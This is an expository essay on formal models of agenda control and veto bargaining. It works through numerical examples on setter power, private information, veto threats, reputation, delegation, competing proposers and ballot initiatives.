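So far, an accepted proposal has ended the bargaining. Many legislatures can return to a bill they have passed, which may let a setter move policy one step at a time. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a setter facing short-sighted voters can lead them through a series of majority votes to almost any outcome. Shepsle and Weingast found in 1984 that voters who look ahead restrict the setter much more, but Shepsle and Weingast assumed that the setter fixes the whole list of proposals in advance.

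In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption. In each round, the setter proposes a replacement for the current default, and the winner of a majority vote between the two becomes the next default. The default after the last round takes effect. The setter makes every proposal but can't commit to later ones in advance, and voters consider how their votes will affect later rounds.

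Their example has four policies and a setter who ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, from best to worst. The following rankings for three voters produce the majorities they need:

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The default is *z*, and there are three rounds. All three voters prefer *z* to *w*, but the setter gets *w*.

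In the last round, the setter proposes the policy it likes best among those a majority prefers to the default. A default of *z* leads to *y*, a default of *y* leads to *x*, and a default of *x* leads to *w*. If *z* is the default with two rounds left, the setter proposes *y*. Accepting it makes *y* the new default, which leads to *x* in the last round, while rejecting it leads to *y*. Voters 1 and 2 prefer *x* to *y*, so they accept.

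In the first round, the voters know that keeping *z* will end in *x*. By the same reasoning, switching to *y* will end in *w*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote for *y*. They would both rather keep *z*, but they can't, because in the last round voters 2 and 3 would abandon it for *y*. A setter who had to fix the list of proposals in advance could get only *x*.

The setter can do this whenever the choice is what Ali and colleagues call *manipulable*, meaning that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. With finitely many policies and nobody indifferent between any two, the setter is certain to get its favourite, whatever the default, if and only if the choice is manipulable and there are enough rounds. One round fewer than the number of policies is always enough.

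A budget on a single scale usually fails this condition. In the simplified town, the board gets $102 million in one round and would like more, but further rounds don't help because the voters at 97 and 100 would reject any increase. When policies differ along three or more dimensions and players care about distance from their ideal points, the condition almost always holds. A setter can therefore gain by bundling a budget with other issues, even issues on which it already has what it wants.

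Dividing money is always manipulable under majority rule, and three rounds are enough. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes how this works. Suppose the default gives three voters 50, 30 and 20 cents and the setter nothing. With one round, the setter takes the 50 cents, and the other two voters accept this because they lose nothing. With two rounds, the setter also takes the 30, and with three, it takes everything. In a legislature of 101, the setter can take the shares of 50 voters in each round, so three rounds are enough there too. The result requires voters who are indifferent between two outcomes to treat that choice consistently. If they don't, the setter gets less in some equilibria.

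The setter also needs a deadline. In the four-policy example with no last round, the outcome is *y* instead of *w*. Once *y* is the default, the voters refuse to move to *x*, because they know the setter would then propose *w*, and a majority prefers *y* to *w*. With a deadline, the setter can offer *x* in the last round, and voters can be sure that no other proposal will follow. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter never does better with unlimited rounds than with a single one, and may gain by creating a deadline if there is none.

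These results assume that the setter knows what the voters want and that the voters don't form a bloc. Ali and colleagues leave open how much a bloc would weaken the setter. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* shows that requiring more votes can help the setter when voters have private information.

A single veto can stop the setter from taking all the money. Without a veto, the setter takes everything by finding, at each step, a majority that doesn't include the voter who is about to lose. No such majority exists against a voter whose consent is always necessary. Suppose the voter with 50 cents in the example holds a veto. The setter can still take the 30 cents and then the 20, because the veto holder loses nothing and consents each time. But the veto holder keeps the 50 cents that the default provided. If the default had given the veto holder nothing, the setter would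 have taken the whole dollar.

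## How a player who can only refuse can gain: secrecy, threats, reputation and delegates

In most of the examples so far, a veto holder who could never propose gained little, because the setter knew exactly what she would accept. She can do better if the setter is unsure of her preferences, or if she can commit to refusing offers she would otherwise accept. Both work only under certain conditions, and the setter can usually respond.

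### Secrecy and menus

In this example, the status quo is at 0 and the setter's ideal point is at 1. The veto holder's ideal point *v* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only she knows where. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal point, so the setter's loss is 1 if the status quo stays.

If the setter knew *v*, it would offer 2*v* or 1, whichever is smaller, and its expected loss would be 1/6. Without that knowledge, it can only guess. An offer of *p* passes if *v* is at least *p*/2, so the expected loss is

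*p*/2 + (1 − *p*/2)(1 − *p*)².

The first term is the chance of a veto times the setter's loss of 1 if that happens. The second is the chance of acceptance times the loss from ending up at *p*. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden find in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) that the best offer is 2/3. A third of veto holders refuse it, and the setter's expected loss is 11/27, or about 0.41.

Secrecy doesn't help every veto holder. One whose ideal point is 0.6 gets 2/3 instead of 1 and is much better off. One at 0.3 refuses the offer of 2/3 and stays at the status quo, but she is no worse off, because a setter who knew her ideal point would have offered 0.6, which is no better for her than the status quo. One at 0.9 is worse off, because she gets 2/3 when she would have preferred 1, which a setter who knew her ideal point would have offered.

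The setter can improve on 0.41 by offering a menu. If it lets the veto holder choose any outcome from 0 to 1, she picks her own ideal point, and the setter's expected loss is the average of (1 − *v*)², which is 1/3. Kartik and colleagues prove that no other menu gives the setter a smaller expected loss in this case, even if some options are lotteries, so the setter does best by letting the veto holder have her ideal point.

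To see why, suppose the setter removes everything between 0.4 and 0.6 from the menu. Veto holders with ideal points between 0.4 and 0.5 now choose 0.4, and those with ideal points between 0.5 and 0.6 choose 0.6. All ideal points are equally likely, so the average outcome is the same as before, but the outcomes are more spread out. A setter with quadratic loss dislikes spread, so the gap hurts it.

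The result depends on what the setter believes. If ideal points near 1 are more likely than those near 0, a gap in the menu raises the average outcome, which may be worth the extra risk. If the setter's loss is also proportional to distance, its best menu contains only its own ideal point. In many intermediate cases, the best menu runs from some minimum up to 1. The setter also shouldn't offer everything if it knows that *v* is at least 0.2. Even a veto holder at 0.2 will accept 0.4, so the setter can drop every option below 0.4.

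Under these rules, the setter gives the most choice to the veto holders who are least likely to agree with it. This reverses the usual theory of delegation, in which a boss gives more freedom to a subordinate who shares the boss's aims. The boss delegates to use the subordinate's expertise, whereas the setter only wants to avoid a veto. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor who can charge murder alone or let the jury choose between murder and manslaughter. The harder the jury is to convince, the more reason the prosecutor has to include the lesser charge.

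Secrecy also depends on how the setter interprets silence. Kartik and colleagues consider a salesperson who decides which products to show, and customers who can prove how much they care about quality. In one equilibrium, no customer reveals anything. In another, they all reveal everything, because the salesperson assumes that anyone who stays silent wants the best product and shows them only that product. Every customer does at least as well in the first equilibrium as in the second, but no customer can bring about the first alone.

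### Repeated offers

A setter who can make further offers learns from each refusal, but being able to make them can also weaken the setter. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good can lose its power this way. Once the keenest buyers have bought, the monopolist will want to cut the price. Those buyers expect the cut and wait for it, so the monopolist has to charge less from the start. If buyers lose almost nothing by waiting, the price falls almost at once to a level that every buyer will pay.

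*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, by Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, applies this argument to vetoes. In its simplest model, the veto holder has one of two possible ideal points, say 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that it is 0.6, and that a player's loss is proportional to the outcome's distance from their ideal point, so the setter cares only about the average outcome. A veto holder at 0.4 accepts up to 0.8, and one at 0.6 accepts the setter's ideal of 1. If the setter can make only one offer, it should propose 1, which passes 85 percent of the time and gives an average outcome of 0.85.

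Suppose the setter can make another offer after a refusal. If a veto holder at 0.6 usually accepted 1, the setter would infer from a refusal that the veto holder was probably at 0.4, and would lower its offer to 0.8. But a veto holder at 0.6 prefers 0.8 to 1, so she refuses 1 and waits. When the players lose little by waiting, a setter who can only lower its offers gets no more than about 0.8. The setter would do better if it could promise never to make a second offer.

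Ali, Kartik and Kleiner found a strategy that avoids this problem, which they call leapfrogging. The setter first offers slightly less than 0.2. The veto holder at 0.4 accepts, because the offer is closer to her ideal point than the status quo is and she expects nothing better later. The veto holder at 0.6 is equally far from 0.2 and 1, so she refuses the slightly lower offer and waits for 1. Her refusal reveals her ideal point, so the setter then offers 1 and has no reason to go lower. The average outcome is close to 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 1, or 0.88, which is better for the setter than even the single final offer.

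The setter can reach agreement with the tougher veto holder first because a veto holder with single-peaked preferences can find an offer too low as well as too high. A seller could not do the same, because every buyer likes a low price and an early bargain would attract the keenest buyers too.

When there are many possible ideal points, the same game can have one equilibrium in which the setter's offers fall quickly and another in which the setter leapfrogs. The players' expectations of each other then determine who gets the surplus. In the earlier case, where *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, these expectations make no difference. If the players are patient, falling offers let each veto holder wait until the offer is close to her ideal point, so the result is nearly the same as with the full menu, which is the best the setter can do. The setter's expected loss is about 1/3,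 compared with 0.41 from a single offer. Repeated offers therefore help this setter, although it would do better if it knew the veto holder's preferences.

Patience also protects the veto holder less if her possible ideal points are far apart. Suppose they are 0.2 and 0.6. The setter's last offer would be 0.4, but a veto holder at 0.6 likes 0.8 just as much as 0.4, so she gains nothing by waiting. The setter can get 0.8 from her and 0.4 from a veto holder at 0.2. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* makes this point and shows that a committee can be weaker still. If a proposal needs at least two votes to pass and the voters have equally precise private information, then in some equilibria a patient setter takes almost all of the decisive voter's surplus.

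### Threats that cost nothing

A veto holder can also speak before the setter makes an offer. *Veto Threats* (Matthews 1989) analyses a game in which her messages are what economists call *cheap talk*: she can send them without penalty and isn't bound by them. It isn't obvious why the setter should listen, since any veto holder can threaten a veto.

The veto player can't credibly announce her exact ideal point, *v*. If the setter believed such announcements, it would respond to *v* = 0.4 with an offer of 0.8, which is no better for her than the status quo. She would do better to claim 0.2 and receive an offer of 0.4, her actual ideal. Matthews proved that talk can produce at most two offers: the setter's own ideal point and one compromise.

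For example, suppose *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, losses are quadratic, and the setter responds to a threat with a compromise *a* and to a friendly message with 1. A veto holder prefers the compromise if her ideal point is below (1 + *a*)/2, the midpoint between the two offers, so everyone below that point threatens. The compromise must also be the setter's best offer to this group. Both conditions hold only if *a*² − 4*a* + 2 = 0, which gives a compromise of 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and a dividing line at about 0.79.

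Veto holders between 0.5 and 0.79 are bluffing, because they would have accepted 1. Those between 0.29 and 0.5 mean the threat and accept the compromise. Those below 0.29 veto the compromise too. The expected losses under each arrangement are:

| Arrangement | Setter's expected loss | Veto holder's expected loss | Chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setter knows *v* | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Single offer of 2/3 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 33% |
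| Threat or friendly message, then one offer | 0.38 | 0.02 | 29% |
| Full menu | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Both sides do better on average with talk than with a single offer and no talk. A veto holder at 0.9 sends the friendly message because she prefers 1 to 0.59, and a threat is informative because veto holders like her don't make one. As Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000) point out in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, threats can work only if some possible veto holders would accept the setter's ideal point. Otherwise nobody would send the friendly message, and a threat would tell the setter nothing. There is always an equilibrium in which the setter ignores whatever the veto holder says.

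The setter would gain a little if it could credibly promise a more generous compromise of 0.5 after a threat. Fewer veto holders would refuse and more would choose the friendly message, which would reduce the setter's expected loss to 0.375. But once it has heard a threat, the setter does better by offering 0.59, so nobody would believe the promise.

### Refusing now to get a better offer later

A veto leaves the veto holder worse off if she prefers the offer to the status quo, so it can be more convincing than a threat. Cameron and McCarty give an example in which the setter's ideal point is 1, the status quo is 0, and the veto holder is either an extremist with an ideal point of 0.25 or a moderate with an ideal point of 0.6. Each player's loss is proportional to the outcome's distance from their ideal point. Both types would accept 0.5, but only the moderate would accept 1. If the setter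 can make only one offer, it proposes 1 unless it thinks the veto holder is more likely to be an extremist.

The moderate would like the setter to mistake her for the extremist, because 0.5 is only 0.1 from her ideal point and 1 is 0.4 away. If she refuses 1, the setter may then offer 0.5, but bargaining may also break down and leave her with the status quo, which is 0.6 away. If the chance of a breakdown is *ρ*, her expected distance after a refusal is 0.1(1 − *ρ*) + 0.6*ρ*, or 0.1 + 0.5*ρ*. This is less than 0.4 only if *ρ* is below 0.6. If *ρ* is higher, the moderate accepts the first offer, so the setter can infer from a refusal that the other player is the extremist.

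Cameron argues that Congress is more likely to revive a vetoed bill if the bill is important. If so, presidents have more reason to refuse acceptable offers on important bills.

A refusal on one subject can also affect the offer on the next. In *Presidential reputation and the veto* (1997), McCarty models an executive who uses vetoes to build a reputation. Suppose the moderate and the setter in the example bargain over two subjects, with one offer on each. If the moderate accepts 1 both times, her total distance is 0.8. If she refuses the first offer and this convinces the setter that she is the extremist, she is 0.6 away on the first subject and 0.1 away on the second, for a total of 0.7. The veto is therefore worthwhile even though she preferred the first offer to the status quo.

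The setter can respond by making the first offer more attractive. If it offers 0.9, accepting both offers gives the moderate a total distance of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the same as a veto would, so she no longer gains from vetoing. When the setter believes there is a 20 percent chance that it faces the extremist, 0.9 is its best first offer. The moderate accepts, which reveals that she is the moderate, and the setter then offers 1 on the second subject. McCarty's model therefore predicts a honeymoon, in which a legislature accommodates a new president at first and becomes less generous as the term goes on.

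This strategy works only if there will be another subject to bargain over, and the setter is unsure of the veto holder's preferences and thinks that her position on one subject is evidence of her position on the next. Cameron and McCarty add that a honeymoon is unlikely when the two sides probably agree, as when one party controls both branches, because the president then has little to gain from looking extreme.

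### Pledges

Secrecy, threats and reputation work only if the setter is uncertain about what the veto holder will accept. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain even without uncertainty by giving up the freedom to concede. If the veto holder cannot accept a poor offer, a setter who knows this has to make a better one.

In 1991, Ingberman and Yao turned this idea into a model of veto threats. As Cameron and colleagues describe it, a president publicly pledges to veto every bill outside a certain range and faces a penalty for breaking the pledge. The penalty might be anger from voters who were promised no new taxes.

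Suppose the status quo is 0, the setter's ideal point is 1, and the setter knows that the president's ideal point is 0.4. Each player's loss is the distance between the outcome and their ideal point. Without a pledge, the setter offers 0.8, and the president gains nothing. If breaking a pledge adds 0.1 to the president's loss, and the president pledges to veto everything above 0.7, the setter offers 0.7. The president would veto any higher offer, because accepting it would mean a loss of more than 0.3 plus the 0.1 penalty, which is worse than the loss of 0.4 under the status quo.

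A bolder pledge backfires. If the president promises to veto everything above 0.4, the setter can still offer 0.7. The president then breaks the pledge, suffers the penalty and ends up no better off than under the status quo. The president's gain cannot exceed the penalty, so getting the ideal outcome requires a penalty of 0.4. In a case like this one, a precise pledge works better than a vague one, because a small breach of a vague pledge brings only a small penalty.

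Cameron and colleagues found that Matthews's model fits the record of presidential veto threats better than the pledge model does. Outside politics, a person known to reject insulting offers in anger may be similarly committed without making a pledge.

### Choosing a delegate

Schelling also noted that a bargainer can commit by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change or whose interests differ from the bargainer's own. Suppose the person with the veto, again at 0.4, can hand the veto to a delegate. The setter knows who the delegate is before making an offer, and has to satisfy the delegate instead.

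| Delegate's ideal point | Setter's offer | Outcome's distance from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (same as the appointer) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 or lower | Nothing acceptable | 0.4 |

The best delegate is halfway between the status quo and the appointer's ideal point, because the setter will offer twice the delegate's ideal. A tougher delegate would accept only a smaller change than the appointer wants, and one at 0 or below would block every increase. Appointing the best delegate leaves the setter worse off, 0.6 from its ideal point instead of 0.2.

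This fails if the appointer can take the veto back. Suppose the delegate is at 0.2 and the setter offers 0.79. The delegate refuses, but the appointer prefers 0.79 to the status quo and overrules the refusal. The setter foresees this and makes the same offer as if there were no delegate. If overruling the delegate lowers the appointer's payoff by 0.1, the delegate works exactly like the pledge. The appointer can get 0.7 by choosing a delegate at 0.35, who will accept that offer. It gains nothing by choosing one at 0.2, because the setter will still offer 0.7 and the appointer will overrule the delegate and lose 0.1.

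The setter also has to know about the delegate. If it believes that it faces someone at 0.4, it offers 0.8, the delegate at 0.2 refuses, and the status quo stays. The setter might offer 0.4 if it believed that the delegate was at 0.2, but the appointer would have no reason to actually appoint such a delegate. A secret delegate at 0.4 would accept the same offer, as well as any offer between 0.4 and 0.8, all of which the appointer prefers to the status quo. A setter who works this out has good reason to go back to offering 0.8.

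Timing matters for the same reason. If the setter can make a final offer of 0.79 before the appointer chooses a delegate, the appointment can't change the offer, and the appointer does best to accept.

### Persuasion by the setter

Veto holders often don't know what they want, though the discussion so far has assumed they do. For example, a legislator may have to vote on a technical bill that an interest group drafted. Kim and colleagues study a setter who can influence what such a veto holder learns about her own ideal point.

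With quadratic loss, a veto holder who is unsure of her ideal point *v* accepts an offer *p* if the expected value of (*p* − *v*)² is no larger than that of *v*². This is true when *p* is at most twice the average value of *v*. If *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5, so she accepts an offer of 1 and the setter gets its ideal outcome by telling her nothing. Her expected loss is 1/3, the same as under the status quo. When she alone knew *v*, her expected loss was at most 0.04, so nearly all her advantage came from knowing her own preferences.

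Silence no longer helps the setter if she might want to move in the opposite direction. Suppose *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Her average ideal point is then 0, so without more information she refuses every increase, and the setter's loss is 1. The setter does best by commissioning a study that shows only whether *v* is above or below −1/3. If *v* is above −1/3, which has a two-thirds chance, her average ideal point rises to 1/3 and she accepts an offer of 2/3. The study reduces the setter's expected loss from 1 to 0.41. If it instead told both sides the exact value of *v*, the expected loss would be 0.58.

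The study produces no false results, but it groups veto holders who want an increase with some who don't. In a third of all cases, *v* is between −1/3 and 1/3, and the veto holder accepts an offer that she would have refused if she had known her ideal point. On average, she again gains nothing over the status quo.

The setter must choose the study's design before it knows the result, and must be unable to hide or alter the findings. A setter who already knew *v* and just made a speech would persuade nobody, because it would recommend an increase whatever *v* was. The veto holder's best defence is to investigate *v* herself and keep the answer private. If she learns *v* exactly and the setter can make only one offer, her expected loss falls from 0.33 to 0.19, and the setter's rises from 0.41 to 0.70.

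## Competition among several proposers

A veto holder can also gain if more than one player can make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether such competition would restore the median outcome, but they expected voters who want low spending to gain significantly from any weakening of the setter's monopoly. The effect of this competition depends mainly on what the rival proposers want and how much money or effort it takes them to make a proposal.

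### Two proposers dividing money

Suppose two proposers each offer to divide 100 dollars with the same responder, in whole dollars. The responder accepts one offer or refuses both, and a proposer whose offer fails gets nothing. A lone proposer would offer the responder 1 dollar. If both offer 1, each has an even chance of getting the deal, and either can secure it by offering 2 instead. The other would then do better by offering 3.

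Two proposers stop raising their offers when a higher offer would not increase their expected earnings. If both offer $97, each expects $1.50, half of the remaining $3, and either could get $2 by offering $98. If both offer $98, each expects $1, and offering $99 would earn no more. The responder therefore gets at least $98, compared with $1 from a single proposer. A third proposer would add almost nothing to this amount. Laboratory experiments with several proposers come close to this result.

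Each proposer bids hard because it gets nothing if the other wins. But when the proposals are public policies, the winning policy also affects the losing proposer, who may be quite happy with it.

### Two proposers on a line

In the earlier example, the veto holder's ideal point is 50, the status quo is 0, and everyone cares only about how close the outcome is to their own ideal point. Suppose two proposers now each submit one proposal at the same time. The veto holder picks the one she prefers or keeps the status quo.

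Suppose the proposers' ideal points are 10 and 90. Either one alone would get its ideal, because the veto holder accepts anything from 0 to 100. When both can make proposals, if one proposes 90, the other can win with 11, which loses to 88, which loses to 13, and so on. Both proposing 50 is the only outcome in which neither can gain by changing its proposal.

Now suppose the proposers' ideal points are 70 and 90. The first proposer offers 70. To beat that, the second would have to offer something between 30 and 70, but it likes all of those outcomes less than 70, so it lets the first proposer win.

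Suppose both proposers want 120. The veto holder accepts nothing above 100, so both propose 100. Neither has a reason to propose less than the other, because each is equally satisfied with 100 whoever proposes it.

| Proposers' ideal points | Outcome | Veto holder's distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 10 and 90 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 and 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 120 | 100 | 50 |
| 120 and 120 | 100 | 50 |

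Other equilibria exist in theory. If both proposers at 120 offered 80, neither could raise the outcome by changing only its own offer, because the other's 80 would still be available. But neither has a good reason to offer 80 in the first place.

The veto holder therefore benefits more from proposers with different aims than from a larger number of proposers. A hundred proposers who all prefer 120 would help her no more than one would, but adding a single proposer whose preferred outcome is on the other side of hers is enough to bring the outcome to 50.

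A rival can also lead a setter to make a proposal when it would otherwise have made none. If the status quo is 60, a lone setter at 90 can't pass anything higher, so it proposes nothing. If it still proposed nothing when facing a rival at 10, the rival could move the outcome to 40. The setter at 90 therefore has to propose a cut of its own, and both again end up proposing 50.

### Choosing between rival proposals

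The veto holder in these cases compares the two proposals directly, but voters often can't. Ballotpedia (2024) lists two pairs of competing measures on the November 2024 ballots, one on abortion in Nebraska and one on electoral systems in Arizona. Voters in such contests can approve both measures, so the law needs a rule for choosing between them.

Under the "highest vote rule", the measure with more yes votes prevails. *Less Can Be More*, a paper on conflicting ballot proposals, shows that the winning measure is not systematically the one closest to the median voter's ideal point. Suppose voters' ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the status quo is 0, and people vote yes on anything they prefer to the status quo. A proposal of 10 gets 95 percent of the vote, and a proposal of 50 gets 75 percent. The proposal of 10 prevails, although 70 percent of voters prefer 50 to 10.

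This changes how the proposers at 10 and 90 compete. The proposer at 10 can safely propose 10, because anything larger gets fewer votes, so the outcome is 10 instead of 50. Voters who prefer 50 could prevent this by voting no on 10, but enough of them would have to do so together.

Electing the setter doesn't necessarily produce the median outcome. If candidates at 10 and 90 could bind themselves to a proposal, both would promise 50. If they can't, voters know that the winner will propose its own ideal point, so they can only choose between 10 and 90.

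### Competing on quality

Proposals can also differ in quality. Hirsch and Shotts (2013), in *Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship*, study drafters who disagree about a policy's direction but all value its quality, such as lower costs or better administration. A drafter invests in quality in advance and loses that investment if the proposal fails.

The decision maker's ideal point is 0, and she can always adopt 0 with zero quality. Her payoff from a proposal is its quality minus the square of its distance from 0. Suppose a lone drafter has an ideal point of 1, and each unit of quality takes it 2 units of effort to produce. Its best proposal is 0.5 with a quality of 0.25, which exactly offsets the distance, so the decision maker gains nothing. The drafter has used all the quality to get a policy closer to its own ideal.

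With a second drafter at −1, neither drafter can settle on a fixed proposal, because the other could narrowly beat it. Hirsch and Shotts show that each instead randomises how attractive it makes its proposal. In this example, their equilibrium conditions give the decision maker an average payoff of about 0.35. If the drafters are at −2 and 2, the average rises to 1.40, because each has more to lose if the other wins and so invests more. *Competitive Policy Development* (2015), the published version of the model, also reports that competition helps the decision maker most when the drafters' preferences diverge.

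The drafters are worse off as a result. In the example with ideal points of −1 and 1, each has an expected loss of 1.27, including the effort of drafting, compared with 1 if nobody had drafted anything. A lone drafter would have reduced its loss to 0.5.

*Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts 2025) adds a veto player on each side of the decision maker and a status quo that can favour one side. The favoured side then has less reason to draft proposals. As the veto players become more extreme, that side stops drafting, and eventually the other side does too. While only the other side is drafting, the decision maker can be better off with the veto players than without them, because that side has to produce a very good proposal to win over the opposing veto player. If only one side is writing proposals, the reason may therefore be a difference in motivation rather than a monopoly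 over the agenda.

### The cost of getting on the ballot

Making a proposal can be expensive even if drafting it is easy. In California, the average successful sponsor spent $755,000 to qualify an initiative for the November 1988 ballot, according to figures that Lupia (1992) cites in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*.

Such costs protect an existing setter. Suppose again that the status quo is 0 and the veto holder is at 50. The setter, at 90, makes its proposal first and can't change it. A rival at 10 then decides whether to pay for a place on the ballot, which would cost it the equivalent of 20 points of distance.

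If the setter proposes 90, the rival can win with a proposal just above 10. It would gain almost 80 points, which exceeds the entry cost of 20, so it enters. If the setter proposes 60, the rival can win only with a proposal above 40. It would gain less than 20 points, so it stays out. The setter's best proposal is therefore 60. In general, for an entry cost of *c*, the setter can get 50 + *c*/2, up to its ideal of 90. If entry is free, the outcome is the median, and if it costs 80, the setter gets 90, as it would with a monopoly on proposals.

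In this example, the possibility that the rival might appear on the ballot moves the outcome from 90 to 60, even though the rival never does appear. Similarly, in Hirsch and Shotts's 2013 model, a drafter who almost never enters can still make the other drafter offer the decision maker a better policy.

A rival has less reason to enter if the setter can amend its proposal afterwards, because the rival then expects competition to bring the outcome to 50 rather than 40. If entry costs 20, the setter can propose 70 without attracting a rival.

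The cost is a larger obstacle if many people would have to share it. A thousand residents might each gain a little from a smaller budget, but each would prefer the others to pay for the campaign. Romer and Rosenthal warned that coalitions of voters with low or moderate demand could be very costly to form, especially when the barriers to entry are high.

### Collusion

Proposers who meet repeatedly can agree not to compete. If two proposers regularly divide $100 with a responder and both agree to offer $1, each expects $49.50 a round. A proposer who broke the agreement by offering $2 would keep $98 once, but if both then offered $99 in every later round, it would expect only 50 cents a round. Keeping the agreement is more profitable if the discount factor is at least about 0.5. With ten proposers, each expects only $9.90 a round from the agreement, and the discount factor has to be at least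 about 0.9. Collusion is therefore harder with more proposers, even though two are enough for competition.

Proposers with opposite aims have less to agree about. For the pair at 10 and 90, the distances from any outcome between their ideal points add up to 80, so whatever one gains the other loses. If the outcome alternated between 10 and 90, each would be 40 points away on average, the same as if it were always 50.

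Two competing proposers can still collude if they bargain over several subjects. If one cares mostly about schools and the other mostly about roads, each can agree not to compete on the subject the other cares about more. Proposers who compete on quality can also gain by agreeing to spend less on it.

### Voters who can't see what they are voting on

Competition works in these examples because the veto holder can tell 60 from 90. Lupia assumes instead that voters know the status quo, which they have lived with, but not exactly what the alternative contains. A more moderate proposal would then win no extra votes, so the setter proposes its own ideal point, and voters have to guess where that is.

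When getting on the ballot is costly, voters can infer something about a proposal without reading it. Suppose the status quo is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and getting on the ballot costs a sponsor the equivalent of 20 points. Nobody would pay that for a change of less than 20, so the proposal must be at or below 20, or at or above 60. A voter at 45 can safely vote no, because the status quo is only 5 points away and the proposal is at least 15 away. In Lupia's laboratory elections, the outcome matched what informed voters would have chosen in 22 of 40 cases when entry was free, and in 69 of 80 when the setter had to pay.

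A reliable endorsement can help other voters. Suppose a voter at 60 thinks the sponsor's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. With free entry, she expects the proposal to be 26 points away on average, so she prefers the status quo, which is 20 points away. If an endorser she trusts reveals that the proposal is an increase, the expected distance falls to about 17, and she votes yes.

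California voters faced five rival insurance initiatives in November 1988, and the campaigns for and against them spent over $82 million. In Lupia's exit poll, people who knew which groups had endorsed each measure but couldn't answer questions about the details voted much like similar people who could answer those questions.

Lupia left competition between setters to later research, but the argument about a single setter suggests that the proposers at 10 and 90 would have no reason to move towards 50 if voters couldn't see the content of either proposal. Each would propose its own ideal point, and a voter at 50 would have to choose between them. But each side would have a reason to publicise what is wrong with the other's proposal, and if voters could check those claims, the proposers would again have a reason to move towards 50.

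According to *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, a responder who can't evaluate a proposal should trust it less the more options the proposer had, because the proposer picks whichever is best for itself. In the paper's main example, a policy picked at random benefits both sides on average, but a responder who can never evaluate proposals should accept the proposer's choice from three such policies and reject its choice from four.

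### What a right of initiative adds to a veto

A veto alone protects a player only from outcomes she considers worse than the status quo. If she can also launch an initiative, she can replace a proposal she finds acceptable but doesn't much like.

Suppose the veto holder at 50 can put her own ideal point to a decisive vote at a cost to her of 5 points. She will do so whenever the outcome would otherwise be more than 5 points from 50. A setter who knows this proposes something she will just tolerate:

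| Status quo | Setter's ideal point | Outcome with a veto only | Outcome with a veto and an initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 55 |
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 55 |
| 60 | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| 47 | 90 | 53 | 53 |

The initiative helps the veto holder most when the status quo is bad for them, which is when a veto is weakest. It also prevents gatekeeping. When the status quo is 60, the setter would like to propose nothing but has to offer 55. The initiative adds nothing when the status quo is close to the veto holder's ideal point.

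These results assume that the median voter can launch the initiative. In practice, the sponsor is usually whoever can pay for the signatures and the campaign. The median voter gains if the sponsor is a group at 10, which competes with a setter at 90, but gains nothing if it is another group at 120. If only one group can afford to put a measure on the ballot, that group becomes an agenda setter itself. Romer and Rosenthal suggested in a note to their 1978 paper that their model of a controlled agenda might suit California's initiatives for this reason.

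## When the drafter and the veto holder want similar things

A veto holder who has no rival proposer to turn to may still do well if the setter wants nearly the same thing as she does. In the basic model, her final distance from her ideal point *v* is the smaller of two gaps:

min(|*s* − *v*|, |*q* − *v*|).

Here |*s* − *v*| is the gap between the two ideal points, and |*q* − *v*| is the gap between her ideal point and the status quo. This follows from the solution of the 1978 model. With *v* = 50 and *q* = 20, it gives:

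| Setter's ideal point | Her distance from 50 without a veto | Outcome with a veto | Her distance from 50 with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| 80 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| 120 | 70 | 80 | 30 |

The veto changes the outcome only when the setter is at 120. It caps the veto holder's loss at 30, and below that cap her loss depends entirely on how closely the setter agrees with her.

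Whether she should try to change the setter or the status quo therefore depends on the setter's position. If the setter is at 60, moving the status quo from 20 to 30 would not help her, but a new setter at 55 would halve her loss. If the setter is at 120, a new setter at 90 would not help her, but moving the status quo to 30 would reduce her loss from 30 to 20.

So the setter's advantage is harmless when the ideal points match, at least if there is a single issue and the veto holder understands the proposal.

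### Small differences on many issues

*The Item Veto's Sting* (Brown 2012) extends the setter model to bills covering any number of independent issues. With two issues, the veto holder's acceptance set is a circle around her ideal point, and with three it is a sphere. The formula for her loss still holds, but the gaps on separate issues now combine as in Pythagoras's theorem, so a gap of 1 on each of 100 issues gives a total distance of √100, or 10.

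Suppose the status quo is 30 away from the veto holder's ideal on one urgent issue and matches her ideal on 99 others. The setter's ideal differs from hers by 1 on all 100. If they bargained over each issue separately, she would accept the setter's proposal on the urgent issue and reject any other change, for a total loss of 1. If the setter puts everything into one bill, she accepts it, because its straight-line distance from her ideal is 10, which is better than 30. With 900 issues, the setter's ideal bill would be 30 away and she would gain nothing. With more than 900, she would veto that bill, so the setter has to compromise.

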